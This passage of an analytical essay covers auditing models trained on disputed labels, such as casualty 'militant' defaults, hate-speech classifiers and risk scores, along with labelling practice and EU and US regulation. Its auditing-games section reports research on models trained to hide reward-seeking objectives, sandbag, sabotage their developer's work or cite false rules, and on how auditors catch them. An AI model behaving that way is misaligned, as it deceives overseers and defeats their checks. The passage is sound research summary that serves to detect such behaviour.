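An evaluator who has neither the institution's files nor outside evidence may still be able to test the model by changing one fact in an input at a time to see which facts change the output. The evaluator can then compare the results with the rule the institution seems to have used.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ in a single fact. The evaluator divides a suspected rule into clauses and writes at least one pair for each. The rule that the Times reported in 2012 had three clauses: the dead person was male, he was of military age, and no explicit intelligence had proved him innocent. A system can apply the first two early. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional story about technology that Airwars says militaries already use. In it, software classifies people loading trucks as "military-aged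 males" from their size and gait.

An obvious test is to give the model two reports of a death near a suspected compound that differ only in whether the dead person is a 30-year-old man or woman. If the model calls only the man a militant, its output depends on sex. But this doesn't prove that it learned the default rule, because men are more likely to fight, so an accurate estimate of who fought would also differ between the two. Changing the evidence about the man is a more informative test.

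| Person killed | Evidence in the report | Probability of "militant" under the reported rule | Estimate of whether the person fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 30 | None | Near 0% | Low |
| Man, 30 | None | Near 100% | Uncertain |
| Man, 30 | One witness says he was a farmer | Near 100% | Lower than with no evidence |
| Man, 30 | Intelligence proves he was a farmer | Near 0% | Near 0% |

The witness's account matters most here because it raises doubt without proving that the man didn't fight. Such evidence should lower the estimated probability that he fought, but under the reported rule it changes nothing. A model whose estimate stays near 100% until the report contains proof that he didn't fight is probably following the rule.

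To test a moderation model, the evaluator could write a post thanking an armed group for reopening a clinic and change only whether the group is listed. If the model accepts background notes, the evaluator can invent a group and state in the note that the US has or has not designated it. A model that removes the post only when the group is designated is relying on the list. If it allows both versions, either designation isn't enough for removal or the model ignored the note. If it removes both, it may be removing any post that thanks an armed group. A classifier that reads only the post needs real names, and real groups differ in more than their legal status, so the evaluator could use many pairs of groups or compare versions of the classifier from before and after a government listed the same group.

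A test of a risk assessment model could compare two defendants with the same age, charge and record, only one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If that defendant gets a higher score, the model uses the neighbourhood. The higher score may correctly predict arrests, but the test can't show that this defendant is more likely to offend. If the scores are equal, the model does not use the neighbourhood itself, though it may use other facts that correlate with it.

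Clauses can also interact, so the evaluator may need to test every combination. Two sexes, two ages and the presence or absence of proof make eight versions of the strike report, and only one counts as "militant" under the 2012 rule. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) used this design for a decision to start a war, varying five facts, including the expected number of civilian victims, to make 32 scenarios. Twenty models judged each scenario ten times in each of two conditions. Their judgements changed when they were tested for alignment, so an evaluator should make test inputs resemble the ones the model receives in normal use.

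A model's answer can change even when nothing relevant has changed. In *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026), a study of gender bias, reordering the answer options alone changed the top answer in 22% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The evaluator therefore needs control edits, such as rewording the report, that should not affect the label. Suppose changing the person's sex alters 60 of 200 labels and rewording the report alters 50. The extra ten are weak evidence of bias. The evidence is much stronger if the man is the one labeled a militant in all 60 cases, while rewording changes labels both to and from militant.

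### Functional test suites

Researchers have written large sets of such contrasts for hate-speech classifiers. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) created 29 functional tests, each a set of short sentences that checks one ability. They chose the abilities by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences and 11 contain harmless ones that closely resemble them. For example, "I love immigrants" differs from a hateful sentence by one word.

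Perspective, a commercial classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, recognised 98.6% of the explicit expressions of hatred. But it correctly classified only 3.8% of harmless sentences saying, for example, that no member of a group deserves to die, and 15.6% of sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it. Another commercial system, SiftNinja, scored 96.2% on the first kind of harmless sentence but caught only 7.9% of the explicit hatred. It did well on harmless sentences mainly because it flagged so little, so an evaluator has to check results on both hateful and harmless sentences.

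Röttger and colleagues left out abilities for which there was no broad consensus about what was hateful. They excluded humour, for instance, which one interviewee called "a value judgment thing". That makes sense for finding clear mistakes, but a test suite for a contested rule needs a separate expected answer for each rival definition. The complaint about the road, for example, would have one expected answer under Meta's old "shaheed" rule and another under its new one.

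Later suites extended the method to other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten, including Arabic. It omits reclaimed slurs (insults that their targets have adopted for themselves) because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) covers languages of Southeast Asia. In one set of its results, the accuracy of 12 language models at recognising hateful slurs ranged from 0% to 100%, but every score was a multiple of one-eighth, which suggests the test had only eight sentences.

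Language models have repeated some of the older classifiers' mistakes. The three models tested in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) misclassified 77% to 94% of sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose models and four moderation systems on 300 posts containing slurs, which members of the affected communities had labelled as reclaimed or derogatory. No system agreed reliably with these labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

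When Chance and Chang put explicit definitions in the prompt, the models changed their explanations more than their decisions. An evaluator who read only the explanations might wrongly conclude that a model had adopted the new definition. Mamaev and colleagues found that definitions changed many labels, but they used newer models and different concepts. Some of Chance and Chang's comparisons are indirect. They counted any "unsafe" verdict from one moderation system as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, although that system also flags sexual content and other hazards.

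### Where editing one fact misleads

A contrast pair tests only the detail that the evaluator changes, and other details may carry the same information. Suppose residents of a heavily policed area average four earlier arrests, while people elsewhere who commit the same offences average two. A model that ignores the address but adds 5 percentage points to a person's estimated risk for each arrest would pass a test that changed only the address. It would still rate residents of the heavily policed area 10 points higher on average for the same behaviour.

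*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) treats race as a social construct that influences other, seemingly neutral facts about a person, so a test that changes race should change those facts too. This requires a causal model of how race affects arrests, for example, and people may dispute that model as much as they dispute the label.

Other edits describe people who could not exist, such as an 18-year-old defendant with convictions going back 20 years. *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) gives a subtler example. Because of segregation, changing a loan applicant's race but not their zip code may produce a profile that is rarely or never found in the population. The model was trained on few such profiles, so its response to one is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

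Popoola and Sheppard instead match each applicant with a real person from the other group who has similar finances and the same recorded outcome. Matching on the outcome would be a mistake when the outcome is the disputed label. An evaluator who paired defendants by whether the police had re-arrested them would be assuming that re-arrest meant the same thing in both neighbourhoods.

*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) raises the philosophical question of what it means to imagine the same person with a different race, and suggests that the idea may only work if race is a biological attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) interprets experiments that randomize the names on job applications more modestly, as changing how an employer perceives race, which is one aspect of race. Contrast pairs require only this modest interpretation. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision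 Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that they capture influence within the model, not causes in the world.

### Feature importance

Feature-importance methods estimate how much a model relies on each input across a whole dataset. In permutation importance, the evaluator shuffles one input's values among all the people and measures how much the model's errors increase. If "adult man" is a single yes-or-no input to the classifier that perfectly predicted the army's labels for the 100 deaths, shuffling it would give about 25.5% of people the wrong value, so accuracy on those labels would fall from 100% to about 74.5%.

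Suppose the data also include a gait measurement that identifies adult men equally well, and the model uses gait instead. Shuffling "adult man" would have no effect, so its importance would be zero, even though the model would still label every adult man a militant.

Shuffling also creates impossible people. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Shapley values, a popular alternative from game theory, divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging what each input adds to every possible combination of the others. Standard versions have the same weakness as shuffling because they fill in the missing inputs as if the inputs were unrelated. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, found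 that this can hide a model's dependence on sensitive attributes. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that someone could also alter a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs to distort the explanations for familiar ones.

Evaluators can avoid most impossible combinations by shuffling an input only among similar people. But *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) explains that this method can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated inputs. People with the same gait measurement would all have the same value for "adult man", so shuffling within that group would change nothing. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) recommends removing or shuffling correlated inputs together and then retraining the model. An outside evaluator can shuffle sex, age and gait together but usually can't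 retrain the model, because that requires the institution's data.

### Probes

An evaluator who can read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, can apply probes to them. Similar probes have recovered correct answers from models that were giving "Bob's" wrong answers.

To show that a model represents both a fact and an institution's verdict, an evaluator needs cases where the two differ. For Meta's old "shaheed" rule, the evaluator could train one probe to detect praise and another to predict Meta's verdict. The praise probe would be trained on posts that don't contain the word and were labelled by people outside Meta. The evaluator would then test both probes on posts like the complaint about the road. If the first probe finds no praise and the second predicts "violating", the model probably represents the two separately. If the first probe finds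 praise and the second predicts "violating", the model may have merged praise with the verdict, or the first probe may have learned to detect something else, such as the topic.

Two checks would make the result more convincing. The first is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which would show how well it can do without any real signal. The second is to change the activations the probe reads and see whether the model's output also changes, which would show whether the model uses the information.

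The second check matters because a model can represent a fact without using it in its decision. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions under hidden rules, each involving one to four of ten named facts. They tested the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words. In one set of tests, which fact the tool was measuring explained 47% of the variation in its scores, and whether the model's rule used that fact explained only another 2%. Whether the rule used the fact explained 56% of the variation for RelP, a tool that traces how much each fact contributes to the output.

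Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent study ten of a model's decisions and predict the rest. When the models had no training in explaining themselves, the agent was right 75.0% of the time from the decisions alone and 79.7% with RelP. For rules involving three facts, as the 2012 casualty rule does, those figures fell to 64.5% and 70.9%. However, the ten examples were random, and an evaluator who already suspects a rule can choose more informative ones. When the agent could also see the models' own explanations, its accuracy rose to 81.8% if the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, but was only 73.1% if they had learned to cite a false rule.

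### Auditing games

Researchers test auditing methods by training a flaw into a model and seeing whether auditors can find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores in training by unintended means and to hide this objective. According to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective without being told what it was.

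A later experiment, described in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, suggests that access mattered a lot. An AI agent played the same game and found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so these rates may be higher than it would achieve elsewhere. Tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to the agent's success. Outsiders auditing a military or moderation model would rarely have access to either the internals or the data.

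*AuditBench* suggests that audits can work without access to a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per attempt, identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many passages for the audited model to continue, which required no access to internals. Tools that read or changed the internals helped with some models and made the results worse with others.

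In *AuditBench*, models trained on examples of a behaviour were harder to audit than models trained on documents describing it. An archive of labels is a set of examples, so an unwritten rule learned from an archive may be harder to discover than a rule learned from a manual. This is an inference, since the *AuditBench* models were not trained on institutional archives.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) is the study closest to the case of a suspected labelling rule. It describes models trained to answer medical questions differently depending on a patient's sex, age or race, for example by choosing a low dose for Asian patients. Tests on paired cases that differed only in that characteristic confirmed that the models had learned the rules. An AI auditor then saw ten biased answers and questioned each model. It identified the race rule most successfully and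 the age rule least, and it did better with models that mentioned the bias more often in their written reasoning (a correlation of 0.79).

In other games the auditors knew what kind of flaw to look for, and the results were mixed. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, auditors had to decide which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified one correctly at first, and two after they were allowed to train the models. Probes showed promise but also flagged harmless models. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a person working with an automated auditor correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless ones. The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs, although they had not been trained to hide.

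Sheshadri and colleagues observe that checking a hypothesis is easier than thinking of the right one. If journalists have reported a rule or an institution has published it, an auditor can start with the hypothesis that the model learned that rule. The AI investigator in *AuditBench* had no hypothesis to start with.

### What the tests can establish

Suppose the model gives all eight versions of the strike report the labels that the 2012 rule predicts, and the control edits change almost nothing. The evaluator would then have good evidence, without seeing any casualty files, that the model treats an unidentified man as a militant until someone proves otherwise. The model could have learned this from news reports in pretraining rather than from the army, and running the same tests on the model before its fine-tuning would help show which it was.

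Testing the model's responses would not settle whether the rule is justified. An official who considers the rule simple logic could accept every result as evidence that the model works as intended, even if a critic concluded from the same results that the army should stop using it.

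## Choosing, stating and limiting a contested label

Builders who learn that a label rests on a disputed rule can do more than use it unchanged or discard it. They can describe it more accurately, record what nobody knows, or let users compare definitions. Each of these options has drawbacks, and none of them ends the dispute.

### Naming the output and publishing the rule

The cheapest change is to name a model's output after the procedure that produced its training labels.

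| Usual name | Name based on the procedure |
|---|---|
| Militant | Recorded as a combatant by agency X, which includes unidentified men |
| Extremist content | Breaks company Y's policy, March 2024 edition |
| High-risk defendant | In Kentucky, 26% of people with this score were arrested again |
| High-need patient | Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs |

A judge who reads the third name learns that the tool predicts arrests and that most people with the score had no new arrest. But users tend to shorten long names, as ProPublica did when it described re-arrests as new crimes, so the full name should appear on the screen or form that the judge uses as well as in a manual.

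A name is too short to state a whole rule, so the institution should also publish the rule, its default for unknown cases and the date of each edition. For the 100 deaths, it could publish "85 militants, including 45 unidentified men recorded by default". Each stored label should include the facts behind it, the edition of the rule used, and whether it was assigned by default. Developers can then find and correct the affected labels when the rule changes, as Meta would need to do with its old "shaheed" decisions.

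Keeping the facts creates privacy risks, and some of the facts may be secret. Publishing a detailed rule can also help people evade it, since someone who knows which signals lead to removal can leave them out of a post. This risk is greater for some rules than others. Fighters could use an army's criteria for choosing targets to avoid attack, but they would gain much less from knowing how it counts the dead afterwards.

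Labels can be widely adopted without a published rule for applying them. Berlin and Swanda give the example of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing AI systems. HarmBench sorts the requests into seven categories, but its creators published no criteria for telling the categories apart. Two popular testing tools, Promptfoo and Garak, include material from HarmBench, so companies that test a safety filter with these tools adopt categories whose boundaries they cannot look up.

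### Keeping "unknown" as a category

A developer could keep "unknown" as a third category instead of leaving the unidentified men out of the training data for the 100 deaths. The classifier would then give an adult man a 47% probability of "militant" and a 53% probability of "unknown", and everyone else a 100% probability of "civilian".

This output is more honest, but it looks worse in a test. The classifier's best guess for every man would be "unknown", which matches the label for 45 of the 85 men. It would also classify the 15 civilians correctly, making it 60% accurate on its own labels. The classifier trained on the default rule scored 100% on its labels, so a developer who compared only these two figures would choose the default rule.

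The 53% also depends on the investigators. If they cannot enter a district, they will record nearly every man killed there as "unknown", and a model given the location will learn to do the same. Staff may also use "unknown" to avoid difficult decisions. Publishing the share of unknown cases for each district and each labeller would help outsiders notice both problems.

An institution often has to make an assumption to act on a case it can't resolve, but it need not record that assumption as fact. People gathering mushrooms should treat an unfamiliar one as poisonous, but a dataset can still list its edibility as unknown. Human Rights Watch argues that the laws of war require an army to presume that an unidentified man is a civilian when it decides whether to attack. If the army kills him anyway, it can record his status as "unknown".

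### Scores under several definitions

A developer can also train a model to give a separate score under each rival definition. For the killing of the general, the model trained on two agencies' pooled labels gave a single score of 50%. Separate scores would be close to 100% under Weinberg's definition and close to 0% under Schmid's, so the user could see that the dispute is about the definition.

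The main cost of using a second definition is labelling. If three people label each of 2,000 reports, a second definition raises the number of judgements from 6,000 to 12,000. It may be cheaper to have people record the relevant facts once, such as who the victim was, and let a program apply each definition. This works for Schmid's treatment of soldiers, but less well for a condition such as "glorifies violence", because deciding whether it is met requires judgement.

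Berlin and Swanda split each of Cisco's harm categories into two labels, one for the user's intent and one for the content of the conversation. If a user asks a chatbot for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the intent is harmful but the content is not. A company with a public chatbot might want to block only harmful content, while an employer might want a record of repeated attempts. A single label would not let them separate intent from content.

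Having several scores also makes it easier for an official to cite whichever one supports a decision they have already made. The institution can limit this by specifying in advance which score applies to which decision.

### Supplying the definition at run time

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a moderation model with downloadable weights. It reads a written policy along with each item and classifies the item under that policy. A company that uses such a model can change its policy without collecting new labels or retraining. If the company publishes its policy, outsiders can use the model to classify the same items under a rival policy.

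Giving a model a written policy is useful only if the model follows it. Berlin and Swanda gave Cisco's long definitions to a model with about 20 billion parameters and compared its labels with those of Claude Opus 4.6. For most labels, the smaller model disagreed with Opus about as rarely as other leading models did, on fewer than 3 conversations per 1,000. GPT-5.4 Nano, another small model, disagreed with Opus about ten times as often, so some models are not capable enough to apply a long policy.

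In some tests, up to 4.8% of the safeguard model's answers were in an unusable format, and Berlin and Swanda left those conversations out. At 4.8%, unusable answers were far more common than the disagreements they were measuring. A company using the model would need a default rule for unusable answers.

Agreement with Opus does not prove that either model followed the policy. Developers should report how often the model is right on cases that the policy clearly decides. They should also report how often its answer changes when they change the meaning of a relevant clause, and how often it changes when they only reword the policy.

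### Why a more valid label can lose

Teams often know that a label is imperfect and use it anyway. In the interviews for *Measurement as Bricolage*, held in late 2023, eight data scientists in education and seven in healthcare described how they had chosen what a model should predict. They then worked through an invented task, such as finding students who were "academically at-risk". They balanced five criteria:

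- **Validity:** whether the target captures the construct.
- **Predictive performance:** how accurately a model can predict it.
- **Simplicity:** how easily the team can explain and maintain it.
- **Portability:** whether it can be used in other places.
- **Resource requirements:** what it costs to collect and maintain.

The interviewees tended to be flexible about validity, but several had fixed minimums for performance. One used an AUC of 0.7 to decide whether to continue a project. The researchers think this is because performance can be summarized in a single number, whereas judging validity requires several kinds of evidence. A classifier that often answers "unknown" would be at a disadvantage in such a team.

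One interviewee, who wanted to predict complications of diabetes, switched from heart disease to kidney function because heart disease proved hard to predict. The inputs included measurements closely related to the definition of the kidney outcome, which made the model's success less meaningful. The interviewee accepted this because the project was meant to demonstrate a method, but would have been stricter about a tool for patients.

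Practitioners may also prefer a simpler target. A director of data science dropped an essay-scoring model with several targets because such models were "a real hassle in practice". Another interviewee combined several measures of student engagement, but colleagues distrusted the result when it indicated that a new product feature had not worked.

One interviewee did put validity first, and abandoned a model for detecting coeliac disease, although it predicted test results well, because doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, and none worked in the military, content moderation or the courts. The study therefore shows how these pressures can operate, but not how common they are in those fields.

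The researchers suggest setting a minimum for each criterion before the work begins, so that teams don't gradually lower their standards. For example, a team could decide to reject any target if a default rule supplied more than 10% of its labels.

### One official definition or several

Institutions have good reasons for wanting a single rule. Thousands of reviewers can't each choose a definition, and people can't predict or effectively appeal decisions that follow no fixed rule. Sometimes the law settles the definition, as it partly does when Meta follows US terrorist designations. A tool such as the PSA may also depend on the definition used to develop it. Berlin and Swanda add that a company's filters, reviewers, evaluators and customer documents all need the same definition, because otherwise any gaps will be filled differently in each.

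Whether a consistent but disputed rule is better than none depends on how people would decide without it. Suppose a rule requires reviewers to remove 100 posts, of which 50 are harmless by the critics' definition. Reviewers who used their own judgement and were right 70% of the time would make 30 mistakes instead of 50. But they would treat similar posts differently, and if they were harsher on posts in one language, its speakers might prefer the rule. A written rule is also easier to challenge, and the institution can stop all 50 mistakes by changing it.

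Critics object that a score makes a political choice look like a measurement, and that others then use it for purposes it was not designed for. A researcher who used Meta's removals to measure extremism would partly be measuring whom the US government had designated. A data scientist interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* had a milder version of this problem after adopting the most common performance measure in research on essay scoring. The resulting model never gave the top score, and some students submitted up to 60 attempts trying to get it.

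A single rule is easiest to justify when the institution has to make one decision and uses the label for nothing else. A company subject to sanctions law needs to know whether a group is on the sanctions list, and even people who dislike the list can agree on who is on it. But the company can comply without calling every post it removes "extremist" or sharing its scores under that name.

The critics' case is strongest when someone reuses the label to answer a different question. The interview study suggests that before reusing a target, a team should compare the old and new settings, including the goals, the available data and the reasons for choosing that target.

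Critics also have a strong case when the default rule decides something as serious as whom to attack or detain, because describing the rule accurately does not make it a good basis for that decision. If an army labelled every unidentified man a militant and can't get other evidence about those men, it should not use a model trained on the labels to select people to attack or detain.

### What European law requires

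The European Union's AI Act (amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10*) will require developers of "high-risk" systems to examine some of these questions. Developers must have suitable practices for labelling data, and these must cover where the data came from and what they assume the data "are supposed to measure and represent". They must also look for gaps and harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. For a tool trained on arrests, this would include the assumption that arrests represent offences and the feedback loop between predictions and patrols.

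Article 10 requires the data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible". That should help with factual errors, but a label that correctly applies a disputed rule is not obviously an error. The article does not itself require developers to test a rival definition or publish their assumptions.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

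Even then, armies will not have to comply, because the Act excludes systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*. Legislators excluded military AI because they considered public international law a more appropriate framework for it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. The boundary may be unclear for counterterrorism, because national security is hard to distinguish from public security, as Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* points out. A terrorism risk score used by both police and an intelligence agency could raise this problem.

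### Proposals in the United States

In 2026 members of the US Congress proposed rules for military AI in the annual defence bill. *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a House Armed Services Committee draft would require the Pentagon to extend its policy on autonomous weapons to AI used for "target development" and for recommending attacks. The extended policy would cover software that suggests whom to attack, even if a person makes the final decision. The Senate's committee approved its own version on 10 June. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the committee emphasized human responsibility but also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Neither version had become law by 5 December 2026.

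Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares these versions with several separate Senate bills. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the Pentagon waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate was no higher than that of trained human operators. This test depends on what counts as an error. If the testers recorded unidentified men as combatants, an attack on a civilian could count as a success for both the machine and the human. The Senate committee's version includes the ban but not the waiver.

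Other proposals would make labels easier to check. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain outputs to people for further review, which is similar to keeping an "unknown" category. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, which auditors with access could use to relabel cases. But Just Security found that none of the Senate bills systematically requires assessments of how AI affects civilian harm, or deals with reviews after strikes that involved AI. Without such reviews, the Pentagon could keep complete records of its decisions and still not learn which of the dead were civilians.

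State proposals on risk assessment leave a similar gap. Oklahoma's SB1618 would require courts to use validated tools, but a tool that predicts arrests can pass a validation that also uses arrests as the outcome.
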